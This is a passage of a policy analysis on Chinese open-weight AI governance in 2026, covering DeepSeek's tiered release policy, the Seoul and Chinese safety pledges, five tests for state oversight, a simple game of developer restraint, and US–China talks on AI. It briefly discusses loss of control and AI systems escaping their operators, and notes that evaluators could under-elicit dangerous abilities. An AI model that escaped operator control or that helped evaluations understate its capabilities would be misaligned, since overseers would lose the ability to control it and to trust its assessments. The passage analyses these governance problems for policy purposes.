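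Relative tiers are also practical. Unlike fixed scores, they don't become outdated when models master old tests, because they compare each model with the best current models. They also focus DeepSeek's effort on models that would give the public a new ability.

I think this argument works for one release but is much weaker as a rule for a whole industry.

If every developer of open models followed DeepSeek's rules, each could publish L2 models that beat the previous best open model, and each release would raise the threshold for L1. The strongest open model could keep improving until it was just behind the closed ones, which are also improving, without anyone having to decide that this level of risk was acceptable.

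The comparison can also miss risks from a weaker model:

- **Cost.** In the British tests, V4 Pro was a weaker attacker than GLM-5.2, but someone could run it almost 40 times for the same money.
- **Willingness.** The strongest open model might refuse most harmful requests while a slightly weaker one accepts them. The L1 tier depends on ability, so only the ordinary safety assessment would catch this.
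- **Choice of tests.** DeepSeek chooses the tests, and its own results put V4 Pro much closer to the leading models than the American government's did. A difference like that could easily change a model's tier.

DeepSeek now has mixed incentives on that last point. A high cyber score used to be good advertising, but it could now lead to a red-line analysis and delay the release. Releasing a model would be easier if testers didn't try very hard to bring out its abilities.

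The policy might not constrain DeepSeek much at first. V4 Pro, for example, would probably be L1 for cyberattacks because GLM-5.2, another open model, did better at the simulated network attack. If V4 Pro was also L1 in the other three domains, DeepSeek could publish it under the lightest conditions.

A useful side effect of tying the L3 limit to the leading closed models is that the limit rises more slowly if their developers slow down. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Delays like these would keep a strong DeepSeek model in L3 for longer, without any agreement from DeepSeek.

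### Judgement and private analysis

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to decide how large a safety margin must be. This is defensible because nobody knows which score on a hacking test corresponds to an unacceptable number of real attacks. A fixed number could also mislead, since a model might reach it by memorising the test or miss it because of a fault in the testers' software. The American companies that signed in Seoul also put few numbers in their thresholds.

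This flexibility means outsiders can't predict what DeepSeek will do or show that it broke its own rule. One committee might require a model to fail every attempt at the defended network, while another might accept one success in ten, and both could record a "sufficient" margin. DeepSeek could keep the flexibility and still give examples of results that would rule out publication, as the Seoul commitments ask companies to do.

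DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model can almost do would help attackers. The model card would still give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. But outsiders need the evidence most for L3 releases, and they would have to trust a summary by the company that wanted to publish the weights. A better compromise would be to let an outside evaluator read the whole analysis and state publicly whether it supports the decision. This would not be a huge step, since DeepSeek has already given up control over one evaluator's findings.

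### Comparison with the two pledges

| | DeepSeek's policy | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with stricter rules for stronger ones | Frontier models | AI models generally |
| Limit on risk | Tiers relative to rivals, plus red lines from an outside framework | Thresholds that each company sets | "Realistic" baselines |
| Duty to withhold | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable or an L3 model lacks a safety margin | Yes, if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | None |
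| Open weights | Separate approval and tests without guardrails | No mention | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Who decides | DeepSeek and its ethics committee | Each company | Each company |
| Public evidence | Model card with a summary of results and reasons | Safety framework and public reporting | Safety measures, limits and risks |

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet its policy contains most of what they require of a safety framework. Zhipu, which did sign, still had no published framework in June. DeepSeek's rules are also more specific than either pledge about open weights. They are narrower in one respect: Seoul signatories promise not to *develop* a model whose risks they can't reduce enough, whereas DeepSeek's rules only require it to stop releases. DeepSeek does assess models during training, but if the results are bad, it says it will find the cause and adjust the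 data, training or detection methods.

Press accounts name only one outside standard as a source for the policy, the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They report no reference to the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments or any regulation, though the 12-page policy may mention them in passing. The ethics committee is consistent with Chinese rules, and the policy would help DeepSeek show that it takes "appropriate safety measures" when it publishes weights. But there is no public evidence that a regulator asked for the policy or that DeepSeek wrote it to fulfil its pledge.

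DeepSeek can also change the policy without the agreement of any other company or authority, and the committee that reviews major changes is internal. The policy's first real test will come when DeepSeek has a commercial reason to publish a model that it rates L3 in at least one domain.

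## Whether state oversight replaces agreements between developers

State oversight in China does not yet replace agreements between developers. The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, which no pledge can do. But it has not said what level of danger would lead it to intervene, and foreign developers can see very little of how it judges a model. Talks between the US and Chinese governments might eventually resolve some of these problems. By early December 2026, the talks had produced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, but no public commitment on when either country's developers should withhold a model.

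### Five tests for a substitute

To do the work of an agreement between developers, state oversight would have to pass five tests:

- **Reach:** it covers weights that people download, as well as hosted services.
- **Harm:** it deals with loss of control and with catastrophic misuse, such as help with making a pathogen.
- **Timing:** it acts before the upload.
- **Force:** it can make an unwilling company comply.
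- **Visibility:** it shows foreign rivals enough for them to rely on it.

State oversight of AI needs to be visible abroad because a developer's willingness to wait depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and some of those rivals are in other countries. Most regulators don't need this visibility. A food inspector who closes a dirty kitchen protects the diners whether or not restaurants in other countries hear about it.

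A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Each number represents how good an outcome is for a developer deciding whether to delay a risky model.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 2 | 1 |

If the developer thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Waiting is better only when *p* is above one half. An agreement between developers helps by raising *p*, and raises it much more if each side can check on the other.

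If the 2 is changed to a 4, the developer's best outcome is to release while the rival waits. Releasing is then worth 3*p* + 1 and waiting is worth 3*p*, so the developer does better by releasing however much it trusts the rival to wait. It will wait only if someone imposes a penalty of more than 1 point for releasing.

A government can impose that penalty on its own companies. If foreign rivals could see it doing so, they would be more confident that those companies would wait. OpenAI would hardly need a promise from Zhipu if it knew that a Chinese regulator held back every model able to take over a well-defended network. But even excellent oversight in Beijing won't make OpenAI more willing to wait if it can't see what the regulator decides.

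In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous for the United States and the world (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech

Chinese leader Xi Jinping has endorsed both open models and control over them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in a translation quoted by The Wire China (2026).

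Xi set out four views on international AI development. The first was about openness and shared benefit. In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026).

Researchers disagree about which half of the speech matters more. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, sees openness as central to all four views and as a long-term commitment. Loke argues that China turned to openness partly because American sanctions since 2018 had led it to rethink its technology strategy, and that the commitment extends beyond open weights to sharing know-how and infrastructure.

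Graham Webster, who researches Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He points out that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, so Xi's use of it was less of a new endorsement than it sounded. "Control" is also a broad word in Chinese policy that covers more than keeping AI systems from escaping their operators.

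Webster's reading is more useful for predicting releases. The speech endorses both openness and control without ranking them for cases where they conflict, so it gives DeepSeek no guidance on whether to upload a model that is excellent at hacking. Officials could cite the speech to praise the upload or to forbid it.

It is also unclear how far regulators share Xi's concern about loss of control. After the conference, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese authorities still understood safety mainly as information control and were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and saw official thinking starting to change. Both have been partly right, because the CAC warned about loss of control in September but created no new duty for developers.

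### Whether silence means approval

Webster makes the best-known argument that the state is already supervising open releases, even when it does nothing visible. The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, but it did not stop the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Webster concludes that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk.

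It is hard to dispute that Chinese authorities have the power to block a model's release. They have already stopped the sale of Manus to Meta, and blocking an upload would be simpler. It is less certain that officials would have acted if they had found a model too dangerous. There are at least three other explanations for their silence.

Officials may not have known how dangerous the models were. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably China's most capable tester of advanced models, but Triolo finds little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a company's model before release, or that its results affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it would test. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some decisions about which models are safe to release may be wrong.

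This explanation fits V4 and GLM-5.2 better than Kimi K3. The British and American findings on K3 came out before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so Chinese officials could have read them in time.

According to an early July Reuters report cited by CNAS, the commerce ministry discussed limits on the best models with developers, and the options went as far as barring public releases. Nine days later, Xi praised open source. At the conference, leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile these reports: the laboratories had not yet heard about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

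The October export control draft supports the third reading, since it gives most open releases an automatic licence. It doesn't rule out a disagreement in July, because a compromise between agencies might also have produced a mild draft.

Until October, no rule required anyone in government to decide whether a set of weights was safe to publish. Without a mandatory review like the one for new drugs, the government's failure to object to a release may only mean that nobody looked, not that it had a settled policy of allowing it. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open models, recommends opening an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively, so the weights would stay closed if a regulator said nothing.

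How much OpenAI can learn from Beijing's silence on Kimi K3 depends on how reliably worried officials would have acted. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that officials found the model too dangerous. If worried officials would have stopped the release nine times in ten, the release lowers that chance to about 9%. If disagreements and missing rules meant they would have stopped it only two times in ten, the chance falls only to about 44%. OpenAI has no good way of knowing which case is closer to the truth, so it can't learn much from the silence.

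Webster's conclusion is modest enough to hold despite most of this, since Webster also says that the government hasn't settled its policy. But it doesn't support the claim that the state examined these models and found them safe.

Another problem is that officials may weigh the risks to China but not to other countries. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for Chinese national security. The engineer argued that most people can't afford the computers needed to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States can but already has better models. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out harm elsewhere, such as to a hospital in Brazil. The Chinese government could reasonably find a release acceptable for China while other countries bear most of the danger.

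### Forecasts of tighter control

Several researchers expect the state to intervene more as open models improve. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen in July that once open models approached the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China might make "the same calculation as the US" and decide that such models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws.

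Cheung and Wang expect the state to adopt tiered rules like those that legal scholars have proposed, instead of a general ban. They also explain why the state would be reluctant to go further:

- China has much less computing power than the United States, and open weights let developers everywhere improve Chinese models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has put the Chinese share at 5% of the American total.
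- Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model more easily when they have its weights.
- Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

The last of these doesn't really require publication, since Alibaba could give a ministry a private copy of Qwen4-Max. The arguments about chips and outside developers are harder to answer that way.

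Webster considers what might change officials' minds. A revolt by dissidents using open models seems unlikely, because they would still have to reach people through online platforms that the state watches closely. A cyberattack is more plausible, particularly if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad and other countries blamed China, as some did over Covid. A demonstration that a model can help someone make a new pathogen is also more plausible. Even then, Webster notes, officials could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data instead of closing the weights.

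Chinese officials may also think they can safely wait. If American models are about six months ahead, the United States will probably run into new dangers first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This strategy is sensible for dangers that show up quickly in hosted models. It works less well for open weights, because by the time an American model causes an incident, people may already have downloaded a Chinese model that is nearly as capable.

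The October draft was the first real test of these forecasts. Its size and capability conditions single out the largest models, much like the tiers that Cheung and Wang expected. But it requires no safety review for most open releases, so for now companies remain almost as free to publish as Loke would expect. On 30 September, Concordia AI published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open weights. A month later it described the new controls as "not the end of open weight", which fits the draft well.

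### The five tests applied

The table compares the state with the two pledges and with the rules that the three companies have set for themselves.

| Test | Chinese state | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments | Companies' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Partly. Export registration probably covers uploads of the largest models | Yes. Companies promise "appropriate" measures when they open-source | Yes in effect, though the text never mentions open weights. Only Zhipu signed | DeepSeek has a rule for weights. Zhipu delayed one model. Alibaba has no known rule |
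| Harm | Mostly no. Binding rules target illegal content and technology transfer, while guidance covers severe risks | Barely. Testing need not cover severe threats | Yes. Each company sets thresholds for severe risks | DeepSeek covers four severe risks. Zhipu cited GLM-5.3's cyber ability |
| Timing | Partly. Registration comes before the upload, but without a danger test | Yes. Red-teaming comes before release | Yes. Assessment comes before deployment | Yes, though Zhipu named its release date before it had finished testing |
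| Force | Yes, though there is no known case of the state blocking weights on safety grounds | No penalty, but some pressure from CAICT | No penalty beyond damage to reputation | None. A company can change its own rule |
| Visibility | No. Chatbot filings are private and there is no public red line | Little. Companies need not publish test results | Good on paper, but Zhipu had published no framework by June 2026 | Partly. DeepSeek promises a summary with each model, but its policy was offline a day after it appeared |

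No column passes all five tests. State oversight is the only arrangement with real power to compel companies, but it doesn't include the Seoul commitments' pledge to publish the level of risk at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model. The two would largely make up for each other's main weakness if Zhipu had kept its pledge and DeepSeek and Alibaba had made one.

The state could fix some of its failures fairly easily. The commerce ministry already requires companies to register before they export a listed model, so it could also ask them for the results of tests run with the model's trained refusals removed. That would improve the state's marks for both harm and timing.

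State oversight would have more difficulty giving developers visibility into each other's work, because visibility can conflict with enforcement. The more a government treats advanced models as a matter of national security, the more readily it will block a release and the less it will say about why. If leaking AI technology became a national security offence, as commerce ministry officials have discussed, a Zhipu engineer might hesitate to discuss a worrying test result with someone at Anthropic, even if both companies wanted to slow down.

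### Whether state and industry measures complement each other

State oversight may build on agreements between developers rather than replace them. The government could enforce rules while companies provide the technical detail, and industry commitments could serve as first drafts of laws, as they did for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and American state laws on safety frameworks. A Chinese law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would combine government enforcement with the transparency of a voluntary pledge.

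DeepSeek's December policy already mixes state oversight with agreements between developers. A state-backed laboratory helped write the policy's red lines, but as far as outsiders know, no regulator told DeepSeek to apply them.

State and industry measures can weaken each other. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules and do little safety research of their own. Those rules mostly don't cover catastrophic risks yet, so companies can leave these risks to a government that hasn't yet asked them to test for them.

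Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly. This is probably partly true, especially for large studies that retrain a model many times. But it is a poor excuse for running no tests, since one attempt at the British network attack cost about a dollar with V4 Pro.

Companies respond to binding rules. Alibaba removed humanlike agents from its Qwen app to comply with one, and DeepSeek reportedly registered its open releases to comply with another. A binding rule on dangerous weights would therefore probably work too. But neither existing rule required any test for catastrophic risk, so these cases aren't evidence that regulators caused the safety precautions of 2026.

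The evidence for quieter pressure is mixed. After the commerce ministry spoke to both companies, Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. But laboratory leaders said in July that nobody was pressing them to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Their statements are some evidence against such pressure, although they were speaking to a foreign visitor, and a Chinese company that wants customers abroad has good reason to play down the government's influence. They also spoke before either GLM-5.3 or Qwen4-Max was released.

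The links to the pledges are weaker still. Neither Zhipu's known statements about its delay nor press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention a pledge, and DeepSeek wrote the most detailed rules of the three without having signed in Seoul. The pledges may have made it normal for companies to have safety teams and red lines, but such influence is very hard to detect.

In at least one case, business reasons for withholding weights came before the commerce ministry's meetings. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's engineers and managers disagreed in January 2026, about six months before those meetings. The engineers favoured publishing all the weights, while the managers were more interested in revenue from the API. The managers' argument is enough to explain why Qwen4-Max stayed closed, without state oversight or an agreement between developers.

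Zhipu, however, faces commercial pressure to publish its models' weights. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said in a 2025 interview that the company has to do so to reach the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API". Whatever it has signed, such a company will find it expensive to withhold a model for long unless its rivals hold back too or a regulator forces it to.

### The US–China talks of 2026

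In 2026 the two governments held their first formal talks on AI risks in two years. An earlier round in May 2024 had led to an agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

- **May, Beijing.** Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, which China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports.
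- **20 September, New York.** Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) had reported that the Americans wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.
- **Late September, Washington.** After a three-day summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).
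- **10 November.** The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).
- **19 November, Shenzhen.** Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The two leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

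Open models were at least close to the agenda. Bessent said in May that he aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is very hard to reconcile with letting anyone download them. The Wire China also cites press reports that the misuse of open-source tools by such actors was one of three AI topics planned for a summit. But none of the announced outcomes mentions model weights.

The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions has no bearing on whether Zhipu should publish a model. It is also vague, as neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

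### Whether the talks could give developers assurance

An incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't help a developer that is deciding whether to wait and needs to know what its rivals will do next. It also suits hosted services better than open weights. A developer may notice if a model it hosts attacks a hospital, and tell its government. But if a criminal gang used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 for such an attack, Zhipu would probably learn about it from news reports.

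The governments haven't publicly settled the basic details either. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

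The arrangement is also between two governments and doesn't include companies, so OpenAI can't use it to learn whether Alibaba has tested its next model. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

Mutual mistrust is a further obstacle. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This suggests that, in the earlier game, Washington would most like to move ahead while China waits. If so, assurances alone would not be enough. Chinese contacts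 told Graylin they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

Some Chinese experts think the Chinese and American governments can make progress anyway. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that an alert system can work without strategic trust if both countries accept that both are vulnerable. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, red-teaming and methods for evaluating models, provided they are mutual. But according to Concordia AI, Cai told Chinese readers that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone, and warned against using AI security as a general reason to restrict open-source models. An American proposal to stop Chinese open releases would therefore be poorly received, but a proposal for both countries to run the same tests on their strongest models before release might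 be received better.

Graylin and colleagues describe a conference session on cooperation where speakers proposed shared test suites, mutual recognition of results, and common definitions of an incident and its severity. Each country would keep its own laws. The speakers cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while they were adversaries. The technical side looks manageable, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British institute's testing software.

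If both governments ran such tests and published the main results before release, developers would have much of the assurance that their pledges don't provide. OpenAI could see that a Chinese model had crossed an agreed level of danger, and could easily check whether its weights were released anyway, because an upload is public. If the promise was broken, OpenAI couldn't undo the release, but it would know soon enough to reconsider its own restraint.

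Withheld models are harder to check than published ones. If Zhipu publishes nothing for six months, it may have nothing ready, or it may be holding back a dangerous model, which it could be using privately to build a better one. To know which, a rival would need to hear about the models Zhipu decided not to publish, and companies are unlikely to disclose them without some protection for commercial secrets.

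China's commerce ministry may be able to give Washington advance notice of China's most powerful open releases, if the United States gives similar notice of its own major models. The ministry already has some advance notice of these releases because it receives the export registrations. It also says that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

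Holding the talks under a trade mechanism risks letting either side trade safety promises for lower tariffs or better chips. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes a treaty unlikely for now, though an exchange of notices wouldn't need a treaty. The next chance to agree on such an exchange is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.
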